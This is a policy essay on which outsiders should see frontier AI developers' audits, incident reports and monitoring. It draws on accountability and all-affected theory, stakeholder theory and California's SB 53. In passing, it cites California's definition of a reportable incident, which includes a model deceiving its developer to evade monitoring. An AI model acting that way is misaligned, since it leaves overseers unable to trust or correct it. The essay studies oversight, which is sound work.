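# Which outsiders should have access to frontier AI developers' audits, incident reports and oversight

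## The channels, the outsiders and the meaning of accountability

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models also hold most of the evidence about how the models fail and how well their safeguards work: test results, incident records, monitoring logs, and the findings of reviewers the companies have let in. Much of it matters to people who have no say in running the companies, from customers who rely on a model's advice to governments that would have to deal with a serious accident. Lawmakers, researchers and the companies disagree over which of these people should see the evidence and what they should be able to do after seeing it.

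Definitions of "frontier" AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance, and counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) uses computation, and defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Performance tracks risk more closely, which is why Brundage and colleagues prefer it. Computation is easier to administer, since a company can usually work out before training starts whether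 the law will cover it.

An outsider is any person or body that neither works for nor controls a frontier AI developer. Directors and employees, including whistleblowers, therefore count as insiders.

### What the channels carry

Outsiders learn about a developer, or try to correct it, through a few regular channels. The most thorough is the audit, in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets some standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues also require the auditor to be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information, which can include model internals, training processes, governance records, the allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company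 supplies to one where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the first level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, provides an example of current practice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on the danger of models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

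An incident report covers a single failure or near miss, and its contents depend on what the relevant rule counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Such an episode might therefore be reported in California but not in the EU. The Californian report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time,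 so an official could learn from it that something went wrong but still have little idea why.

Complaint routes carry information from outsiders to the company. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, California requires it to publish a way for people to contact the company. The provision does not require the company to reply.

Standing oversight gives an outsider continuing access. The argument for it is that companies change their models and software so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access did not include customer data,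 legally privileged information or model architecture.

### Five kinds of access

"Access" covers several different powers, and a dispute about who should have it often turns out to be a dispute about which one.

| Kind of access | What the outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read what a developer or an authority releases | Anyone can read the safety framework that California makes large developers publish |
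| Submitting reports | Send in evidence of a failure | Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Inspecting | Examine records, systems or staff directly | METR read passages missing from Anthropic's public report |
| Questioning | Put questions and get answers | METR sent Anthropic questions about specific parts of the report |
| Deciding or sanctioning | Order a change or impose a penalty | California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation |

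In practice, a person can have one of these powers without the others. In California, members of the public may submit incident reports, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only those from developers; it "may" review the public's. The Legislature also exempted developers' reports from the state's public records law, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the state will instead issue a yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated, to the Legislature and the Governor. So a person injured by a model failure could report the incident to the state but could not use the records law to read the company's account of it. That person also could not sue for the penalty, because only the Attorney General can.

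Different kinds of access have different justifications. The case for letting outsiders submit reports is that they know things the company does not. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that when harm is spread thinly, detection may depend entirely on the people affected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that pooling reports from developers and downstream users narrows the gap between what industry and government know. People can report incidents without understanding a model's training or being trusted with confidential information about it.

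Inspection does require those things, and proposals for it tend to give different recipients different information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. Information on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent domain experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. The general public would receive nothing directly. Kolt and colleagues concede that the information is hard to sort cleanly, because a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial capability that a rival would like to have.

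The power to decide is also separate from the expertise to inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has that expertise but cannot require a change to a model or block a launch (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). An argument for giving it this power would have to be about legal authority rather than its skill at testing models.

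### Who the outsiders are

Regulators and prosecutors are the outsiders with the most power, since they can demand documents and go to court. In the European Union, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a scientific panel may issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, which may lead the Commission to request access to the model. Public testing institutes, such as Britain's and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to the state but work largely through cooperation. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems before release, which developers then addressed.

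Private and nonprofit evaluators do similar work by agreement with the company. METR is one. Others, now working with Anthropic, include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Developers choose their own evaluators, and experts have told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Independent researchers have no such agreement to protect, but they work mostly from public products and documents, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened a bad result.

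Users range from individuals to businesses that build products on someone else's model. *The Law of Stop* proposes giving business users access to the provider's documented validation and testing procedures, which the provider must already compile in case an authority requests them. Third parties harmed by an incident are in a weaker position because they neither chose the product nor signed a contract, and incident reports can omit them altogether. Sidhu and colleagues found that the impact questions in the European Commission's draft reporting template focus narrowly on users, whereas the OECD's form covers effects on groups such as children, trade unions or businesses.

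Some harms to affected communities look trivial one at a time and become severe only in aggregate, so no single report would reveal them. Foreign states have to live with models released worldwide by companies they do not regulate. California's law allows officials to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The last group, the general public, includes members of all the others and has no office or spokesman of its own.

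Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) take a wider view of the field in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*. They include investors, creditors and insurers, who can press a developer through money and contracts, and they argue that no single mechanism is sufficient. They also want users to answer for how they use a model. Someone who uses a chatbot to run a scam is an outsider, but his duty to account for his own conduct outweighs his claim to an account from the developer.

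### Accountability as a relation

A company is not accountable to someone just because they are on this list. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to stand for almost any good quality in an institution, and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament or a court.

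The relation usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, often why. The forum can then question the actor and challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and consequences may follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a more recent introduction to the subject, still presents these steps as the usual account. It adds that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens, but accountability basically comes afterwards.

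Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because he did not want a definition that excluded ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone yet often obtain redress. Consequences can be informal, as when bad publicity ends a career. They can also come from somebody other than the forum that did the questioning. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But Bovens argued that there has to be a real possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely providing information.

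This is why publishing a report falls short of accountability. Transparency may give a forum the information it needs to start work, but a document on a website is addressed to nobody in particular, and its readers cannot oblige the company to explain a gap. In California, a developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts where it can. Readers can then see that something is missing, but they have no right to inspect it.

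Anthropic's February risk report shows the difference. Publication completed, at most, the first stage. The second began when METR sent its questions and got answers, and the third when METR published its own review of the section's argument. METR then updated its review, anticipating changes to the report that it expected to appear in the public version. If the review prompted those changes, that is a modest consequence. METR could apply pressure by publishing its opinion, and by publishing again if the final wording changed its mind. People who might be harmed by an error in the report could read the result but took no part in the exchange.

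How far such arrangements count as accountability depends on what "obligation" means. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, whose duties to report often have a basis in law. He allowed that an obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, but he required that the actor not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that invites a reviewer in but controls what the reviewer may publish has not really met that condition. One that gives up its veto over the findings, as Anthropic did with METR in October 2026, comes closer, although a later change of policy could presumably end the arrangement.

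Rost, writing in April 2026, was much harsher. He applied Bovens's three stages to the voluntary safety commitments of frontier developers and rated their accountability as "failing", because the companies chose what to disclose, no forum could demand justification, and no body could impose consequences. He was plainly right about the lack of legal compulsion. But he also described the regime as self-reporting without external verification, which was too strong even then, because METR had already seen an unredacted Anthropic risk report and interviewed key employees in a pilot review of October 2025. Rost rated the British institute "adequate", but much of his evidence concerns the institute's own openness and its answerability to Parliament, which do not make the companies it tests accountable to it. He acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

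Under Bovens's scheme, a developer could also face five kinds of forum: political (such as parliaments and voters), legal (the courts), administrative (such as auditors and inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups, charities and clients). Each asks for different information and applies its own standards, so an organisation can satisfy one and fail another, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. He was least sure about social forums, which often lack any power to judge or sanction and are sometimes too loosely defined for anyone to report to. Affected communities and the general public mostly belong to this category, so the people with perhaps the most at stake are the hardest to turn into a forum.

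Outsiders who inspect a developer may not need to judge it themselves, because others can do so using their findings, much as parliaments use the reports of audit offices. The European arrangement that *The Law of Stop* describes has a similar division of work, in which the scientific panel raises the alert and the Commission can then ask for access to the model.

The definition does not settle who should fill these roles. Bovens noted that some forums have entrusted power to the actor, as a parliament does to a minister, while others, such as courts, have not. The right to demand an account must therefore rest on something beyond the definition. It might rest on being affected by what a company does, having influence over the company or being subject to its influence, or having delegated authority to it. Which outsiders should be the forum for each channel, and why, depends on how strong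 each of these grounds is.

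## The argument from being affected

When people demand an account from a company, the reason they give most readily is that its decisions affect them. Political theorists formalize this reason as the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a volume of essays on the subject, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval.

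People usually trace the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that anyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he soon listed its problems. Schooling and zoning affect different people in the same city, so the electorate would have to change from issue to issue. People who pay more tax might seem to deserve more votes. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in United States elections, and Dahl suspected there was some wisdom in it.

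Dahl was writing about governments. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, extends the principle to companies, charities and other organisations because he thinks states can no longer control many of the bodies that shape their citizens' lives. In his version, a person should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, its decisions "regularly or deeply" affect that person's important interests. He argues that without this influence, the organisation may disregard those interests, and the person loses some control over their own life.

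Applied to a frontier developer, the argument runs as follows.

1. The developer's decisions regularly or deeply affect the important interests of some outsiders.
2. People should be able to influence decisions that affect them in this way.
3. So those outsiders should be able to influence the developer.
4. They cannot do so without knowing what the developer knows about its models' risks.
5. That knowledge is in its audits and incident records.
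6. So those outsiders should have access to the audits and incident records.

The literature on the principle is mostly about the first three steps. Anyone who wants the records needs the other three as well.

### From influence to information

Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Fung distinguishes four ways of influencing an organisation and illustrates them with wages. A worker can bargain with her employer or vote for a politician who enacts a minimum wage. She can also have influence without doing anything. Generous welfare provision makes her less dependent on the job, which strengthens her bargaining position, and strong pro-labour norms in the community may push wages up. Fung thinks any of these routes could satisfy the principle, and only bargaining clearly requires the worker to know much about the firm. Similarly, a hospital patient who has never heard of a frontier developer could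 influence it through a legislature that regulates it, provided that the regulators have read the audit.

This definition is so generous that almost any company could pass the test by pointing to social norms. Fung concedes that influence has to rise above some threshold, and be fairly distributed, before it counts as democratic, since even dictators respond a little to the fear of revolt, but he does not say where the threshold lies. On his account, somebody with real power over the developer has to know what the audit found, but not every affected person does.

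In *Infotopia*, Fung (2013) argues that large organisations should disclose information publicly in proportion to the threat they pose to people's vital interests, whether or not a government already holds it. He wants detailed data so that agencies and outside groups can analyse it and put it into a form that ordinary people can use. For medicines and medical devices, he would publish the full record of reported side effects. He also includes harm to people who are neither customers nor staff, such as the victims of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. A record of AI incidents resembles a record of side effects, so his argument supports publishing a good deal of it.

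An audit of a model that is good at hacking is a harder case. Fung justifies disclosure on the grounds that people need information to protect themselves. Suppose the audit describes which hospital systems the model broke into and how. Publishing those details would help attackers before most hospitals could repair their systems, which would increase the threat that disclosure is meant to reduce. A warning about the kind of software at risk would help the hospitals more and the attackers less.

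### Deciding whom a decision affects

If a developer releases the hacking model, criminals may use it against hospitals and harm patients. If the developer holds the model back, it won't affect those patients. So whether the patients count as affected depends on the choice they want to influence. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), whom Fung quotes at length, concluded that a principle covering only those *actually* affected is incoherent, because nobody can identify the participants until the decision has been made. Frederick Whelan (1983) had already objected that the principle would require a different constituency for every decision. Carol Gould, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024), adds that somebody would have to decide who is affected each time, and somebody else would have to decide who decides that. Theorists call the general question of who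 belongs in the deciding group the boundary problem.

Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom a decision could *possibly* affect. He accepted that this meant "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading but points out that it defeats the purpose, since people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries. Gould has the more practical worry that, with billions of participants, each person's contribution would be minuscule.

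Fung replies that there is no need for a permanent boundary. He imagines two neighbouring towns that govern themselves separately without harming each other. If one starts building power plants that send toxins into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions and should be included. Fung answers Whelan's complaint about shifting constituencies with "Guilty as charged", and adds that people already take part in school councils, unions and local boards whose memberships overlap and change.

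This works well when the harm is gradual and the decision can be changed. It works less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody can recall the copies. By the time the patients had shown that they were affected, they would have little left to influence. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists a middle option between actual and possible effects, which is to count the people a decision will *probably* affect. For decisions that cannot be undone, some version of this option looks unavoidable, and it requires estimating the risk beforehand.

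Others still include everyone affected but give them unequal influence. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. A stake is how much the choice between options affects someone's interests, meaning their flourishing and not only their money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase a person's stake. They argue that giving equal power to people with very unequal stakes is disrespectful, because it subjects those with a lot to lose to the will of those with little at stake.

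They also prove a small theorem. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, that person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the gains of its supporters, measured by f, add up to more than the losses of its opponents. The vote therefore selects the option with the higher total of f, which rules out the cycles that can occur in ordinary majority voting. A vote is still useful when the stakes are roughly known, because a stake shows how much the choice matters to a person's interests but not which option the person prefers.

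A threshold is simpler to administer. Gould would give outsiders a right of input when a decision seriously threatens their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, focuses on self-determination and self-development, and makes people's claims proportional to how much a decision affects these. A threshold also helps exclude a rival developer that loses customers to a new model. The rival is affected regularly and deeply, yet hardly anyone thinks this entitles it to read the audit. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues more generally that arguments from the principle leave it unclear what is wrong with being affected. Losing a sale in fair competition is an effect, as is losing access to emergency care, but only the latter looks like grounds for a complaint.

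The all-subjected principle narrows the group differently, giving a say only to those whom a decision binds or coerces. This fits the traditional view that citizens may vote because the state can force them to obey. Who counts as coerced is also disputed. Arash Abizadeh argued that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them. David Miller replied that keeping people out prevents them from doing one thing but does not coerce them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) work out what they consider the best account of being subject to a law and still find serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think has to supplement it anyway.

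An AI developer sells a product and cannot punish people who refuse it, so under a strict all-subjected principle nearly all outsiders would have to take their claims to governments.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that is good at hacking. All the numbers below are invented. Harm is on a scale where 1 is a minor nuisance and 1,000 is death, and the chance is the added probability that a person suffers the harm because the decision goes against them. A person's stake is the chance multiplied by the harm. Each person appears in only one row, and badly-off people get no extra weight.

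| Group | People | What each stands to lose | Chance | Harm | Stake per person | Stake of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 10 million | A useful tool, if the company holds the model back | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 2 million |
| Patients of hospitals with old software | 500,000 | Prompt treatment, if attackers shut a hospital's systems | 1% | 500 | 5 | 2.5 million |
| Residents near a data centre | 20,000 | Quiet and cheaper electricity, if demand for the model grows | 50% | 4 | 2 | 40,000 |
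| The rest of the world public | 8 billion | A day without banking or similar services | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 | 40 million |

The versions of the principle rank these groups very differently.

| Version | Groups with a claim, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected | All four, with no ranking |
| Regularly or deeply affected | Patients (deeply); residents and users (regularly) |
| Proportional to stake, person by person | Patients, residents, users, world public |
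| Proportional to stake, group totals | World public, patients, users, residents |
| Serious threat to basic human rights | Patients only |
| Bound or coerced | Nobody, or users if terms of service count |

In a vote among the first three groups with one vote per person, the 10 million users defeat the 520,000 patients and residents, and the company releases the model. If votes are weighted by stake, the users have 2 million votes against 2.54 million, and the company holds the model back. Brighouse and Fleurbaey had this kind of case in mind, where a large majority with little at stake imposes a serious loss on a minority.

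Once the world public is included, it has about 90% of the total weight, although one patient has 1,000 times the weight of one member of the public. Whether the patients come first therefore depends on whether one compares individuals or groups. Individual stakes seem the better guide to who should receive detailed information, because detail helps a person with a lot to lose but is of little use to someone with a stake of 0.005. Group totals are a reason for a government, which acts for very many people, to pay attention to risks that are tiny for each of them.

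The result is also sensitive to the risk estimate. If the chance of harm to a patient were 0.7% instead of 1%, the patients' total would fall to 1.75 million, and the users would win the weighted vote among the first three groups. The developer's audits and tests probably contain the best evidence for that figure. Outsiders could not work out their own stakes without it, so a company that kept its risk estimates secret would also keep people from finding out whether they had a claim.

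### How writers on AI use the principle

*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious use of this argument. It holds that every individual and community affected by AI systems has a right to shape, critique and govern them, through arrangements such as local AI councils and public audits. It contrasts this with familiar rights to an explanation or to contest a decision, which give a person a remedy for one outcome but no say over a system's aims or which risks are acceptable. It adapts Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation to citizen control, into four tiers. On the lowest tier, people are just consumers who may fill in a survey.

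Mushkani and colleagues base their case on contribution as well as on being affected, arguing that AI companies rely on data that the public produced. Fung and Gray report a similar view from the political theorist Laura Valentini, a non-citizen living in Britain, about the Brexit referendum. She thought she deserved some influence because she helped to sustain the country's cooperative arrangements, and not simply because the result affected her. Mushkani and colleagues also concede that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability may limit participation in high-stakes fields such as health care. Frontier safety auditing seems to be another such field.

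William Chan, a Cambridge political theorist, is more sceptical in *The Boundary Problem of Democratising AI in the Workplace* (2026). He considers four grounds for including someone in a company's decisions about AI: being affected, being subject to the company's authority, sharing solidarity with the other participants, and the good effects of inclusion. Employees have a strong claim on these grounds because they share a culture and have to follow orders. Outsiders are affected, but Chan thinks they fail on the other three grounds. He concludes that being affected justifies including their voices "to a modest degree", but not giving them an equal say in research or internal oversight.

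Chan's argument is convincing against giving outsiders equal votes but weaker against giving them access to information, because a patient can receive a warning without becoming a member of the company. Chan also acknowledges that employees who share an interest in the company's success might unanimously support a dangerous practice, and that a more democratic workplace would only make that practice look more legitimate. He therefore wants democratic states to put pressure on companies from outside.

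The best-known attack on democratizing AI is Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He makes five objections to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The demand rests on weak grounds, because nothing about AI requires this kind of legitimation. It duplicates existing institutions. Participation takes time and money, which creates new injustices. The demand is morally short-sighted, since a democratic procedure can produce bad outcomes. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

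His objection about cost is strong against Goodin's version, which would give 8 billion people a say in the hacking model, but weak against a warning to hospitals. The objection about duplication depends on what the existing institutions do, and in California they would give patients little, since the state exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. The objection about legitimation will persuade people who think that only coercive power needs democratic approval. Fung rejects that view, pointing out that an employer can restrict a worker's freedom as much as a law can.

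*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) replies to sceptics in general, identifying eight initially plausible arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions. It allows that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. A defender of the all-affected principle could in any case accept Himmelreich's preferred remedy. On Fung's definition, a patient who votes for a government that regulates developers well already exercises influence.

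### What kinds of access the argument supports

Being affected, by itself, gives outsiders a good claim to be notified. People cannot protect themselves from a risk they don't know about, and in the worked example they could not find out how large their stake was. People with a larger stake should get more detail. Hospitals could be told before the release what kind of software the model can attack and what to repair, while a published summary would be enough for most people. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire", which signals that something may be wrong when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. Notice lets those affected raise the alarm themselves.

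Affected people also have a claim to a way of reporting harm. Gould argues that decision makers should hear from distant people rather than just imagine how they will fare. Residents near a data centre know about noise and electricity bills that an audit of the model would never record. But somebody has to read the reports, and a law like California's, under which officials "may" review them, does not ensure this.

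The claim to reasons is a little more demanding. The developer would have to explain to the hospitals why it thinks the benefits of the release justify the added risk to patients, and respond if they point out something it missed. The hospitals could question the developer in this limited way, but they could not demand documents. Mushkani and colleagues would probably see this as one of the lower rungs of the ladder. Macdonald, in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, also reads the principle as distributing political power rather than guiding what powerful people choose to consider. On that reading, reasons alone would not be enough, and people whose lives were threatened by a release should have a share in the decision, directly or through representatives. Gould partly supports this, since she would grant outsiders full participation in some cases where they stand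 to be more affected than the people deciding. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, doubts that a vote would protect the people affected, because minorities get outvoted and people voting on a global scale may lack the information to use their voice well. For the patients, a firm legal limit on what companies may release could be worth more than a tiny share of a worldwide vote.

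A patient affected by a model is protected when a competent person who does not work for the developer has inspected it and she can learn the result. Her stake supports a demand for such an inspection, but it does not give her a right to inspect internal systems herself. Having a lot to lose does not teach anyone to read a model's test logs, and she gains nothing from handling details that would endanger her if they leaked. Her stake also does not determine who should carry out the inspection. That depends on who appoints the inspector and who can dismiss an inspector whose findings are unwelcome.

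## Stakeholders, influence and delegated authority

Anyone who can appoint or dismiss an inspector has influence over the developer. Many writers consider influence itself a reason for accountability, and they take much of their vocabulary from management theory, which popularised the word "stakeholder".

R. Edward Freeman, the American scholar who did most to popularise the word "stakeholder", traced it in *Strategic Management* (1984) to a 1963 memorandum from the Stanford Research Institute, in which researchers used it for groups "without whose support the organization would cease to exist". That definition covers a bank that lends to a company, but probably not somebody living downstream of its factory. Freeman's own definition covers both, because it includes any group or individual who can affect whether an organisation achieves its objectives, or who is affected when it does.

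Freeman defined stakeholders as those who can affect a company or are affected by it, but people often meet only one of these conditions. An investment fund that could refuse to finance a developer's next data centre can affect the company. A patient whose hospital shuts down after criminals attack it with the company's model is affected by the company but has almost no influence over it. Freeman was advising managers who wanted no surprises, so it made sense to put everyone on one list. He thought some companies even had to count terrorist groups as stakeholders, because these could disrupt the business. Managers can use such a list to decide whom to watch, but it doesn't establish who deserves to read an audit.

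ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, uses a similarly broad definition in *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, which draws stakeholders as rings around the company. Programmers and product managers are at the centre, regulators and business customers are further out, and people who only experience the results are further out still. People further from the centre have less influence over the design but may be harmed just as much.

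Freeman defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organization's objectives. Influence-based theories divide between these two conditions. Some hold that a company must answer to outsiders because of its power over them, while others start from the leverage outsiders have over the company.

### The developer's power over outsiders

The political scientist Robert Keohane (2002), in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, distinguishes an organisation's internal accountability to its own members from its external accountability to outsiders whose lives it affects. One can work well without the other. For example, Greenpeace promoted a campaign against fur sealing that damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunters in the Arctic. Members who disliked the campaign could leave, but the hunters were not members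 and did not have that option.

Companies have the same gap. Shareholders have a common interest in profit, so there is little reason to expect them to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense (Grant and Keohane, *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, 2005). A developer could report every known flaw in a model to its investors without telling the hospitals about them.

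Keohane also thinks that the more powerful an organisation is, the more accountable it needs to be. Bad publicity can cripple a small charity, while a state or a very large corporation may be able to ignore it. If he is right, the developer of a model that can break into hospital systems should answer to outsiders more fully than a start-up that sells a scheduling app. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), he says that accountability of any kind requires the people demanding an account to have information and be able to impose sanctions.

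In *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), the political theorist Terry Macdonald proposed new institutions for external accountability. Corporations, states and other powerful bodies would answer directly and democratically to the individuals whose autonomy their decisions "prospectively" constrain. This is narrower than the all-affected principle, because a decision can affect people without limiting their ability to run their own lives. A slightly higher electricity bill may not qualify, but losing access to emergency care surely does. Because prospective constraints count, the patients would have a claim before the release, while the developer can still change its mind. However, much depends on which constraints are serious enough to count, and people will disagree about that, as they do about who is affected.

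### Participation and delegation

Grant and Keohane draw on the history of democratic thought to distinguish two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. Under the participation model, the people affected by the powerful have this right, while under the delegation model it belongs to the people who entrusted the powerful with their power.

Each model has a strict and a loose form. Under strict participation, officials follow the instructions of the people affected, as in a direct democracy. Under the loose form, a leader acts freely and the public judges the results. Under delegation, an official can similarly be an agent, who must do what the principal wants, or a trustee, who uses his own judgement within the duties of the office. Judges are trustees, since part of their job is to resist the people who appointed them when those people want to bend the law. An auditor should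 be a trustee too, because one who only carried out the client's wishes would be no use to anybody else.

The World Bank shows how the models conflict. Governments created it, fund it and control its board, and when its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz antagonised the United States government, he had to resign. Grant and Keohane say this is proper under the delegation model. Yet the Bank also speaks of empowering poor people, the people its policies affect most. Each side is right under its own model when Bank officials think they are thoroughly accountable and critics think the officials are hardly accountable at all.

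Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The right-hand column below applies them to a frontier developer.

| Mechanism | Who demands the account | What it could look like for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | The board dismisses the chief executive |
| Supervisory | An organisation with authority over another | A state agency examines the company's safety work |
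| Fiscal | Funders | A public funder withholds a grant until it gets a report |
| Legal | Courts | A prosecutor sues over a missing incident report |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Lenders charge more, or customers leave |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Other developers stop sharing safety findings |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Bad press makes it harder to recruit staff |

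The first four mechanisms rely mainly on delegation. Grant and Keohane class the last three as participation. That seems generous, since a lender who raises the interest rate is protecting a loan and may not care about the hospital. They left out an eighth mechanism, elections, because there are none at the global level.

The mechanisms also need different kinds of access. A supervisor or a court can demand unpublished documents, but the last three mechanisms depend on publication because customers, peers and the public have no such power. Grant and Keohane find that firms face supervision and courts at home, but abroad mostly face markets and reputation, which work best against companies with brands to protect. Activists could damage Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories because shoppers knew the name. Frontier developers have well-known chatbots, but a patient is unlikely to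 know which developer's model her hospital's software uses, or which model the attackers used.

### Outsiders' leverage over the developer

Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood started from the other half of Freeman's definition. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), they tried to explain which claims managers take seriously. The salience of a claim, meaning the priority managers give it, depends on how many of three attributes they believe the claimant has:

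- Power is the ability to make the company do something it would not otherwise do, by force, by money or other resources, or by conferring and withdrawing esteem.
- Legitimacy is a general perception that the claim is proper by a society's norms.
- Urgency means that the claim cannot wait and matters a great deal to the claimant.

Power, legitimacy and urgency can combine in seven ways, and people with none of the three are not stakeholders. A stakeholder with only power is "dormant", one with only legitimacy is "discretionary", and one with only urgency is "demanding". Power and legitimacy make a "dominant" stakeholder, power and urgency a "dangerous" one, and legitimacy and urgency a "dependent" one. A "definitive" stakeholder has all three. Managers give low priority to stakeholders with one attribute, moderate priority to those with two and high priority to those with three.

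Suppose a model has failed and injured people, and outsiders ask to see the developer's unpublished records of the incident. The ratings below are judgements about how a typical manager would see these outsiders.

| Outsider | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator investigating the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
| Large customer whose own product relies on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitive |
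| Major investor | Yes | Yes | Only if the company's value is at risk | Dominant |
| Evaluator | Little, since the developer chose it | Yes | Seldom | Discretionary |
| Individual user whom the failure did not hurt | Little | Yes | No | Discretionary |
| Injured person | Little | Yes | Yes | Dependent |
| Future generations | None | Yes, though some managers would disagree | Nobody can press the claim | Discretionary at best |
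| Extortionist who has stolen some of the records | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous |

This looks plausible as a forecast. The regulator and the large customer will probably see something, and the injured person will probably get only a letter. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024, *Internet Policy Review*) offers some evidence for the general pattern. It describes how technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue, while civil society organisations often have to rely on personal contacts or a public scandal to get a response. Most of its examples concern social media, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

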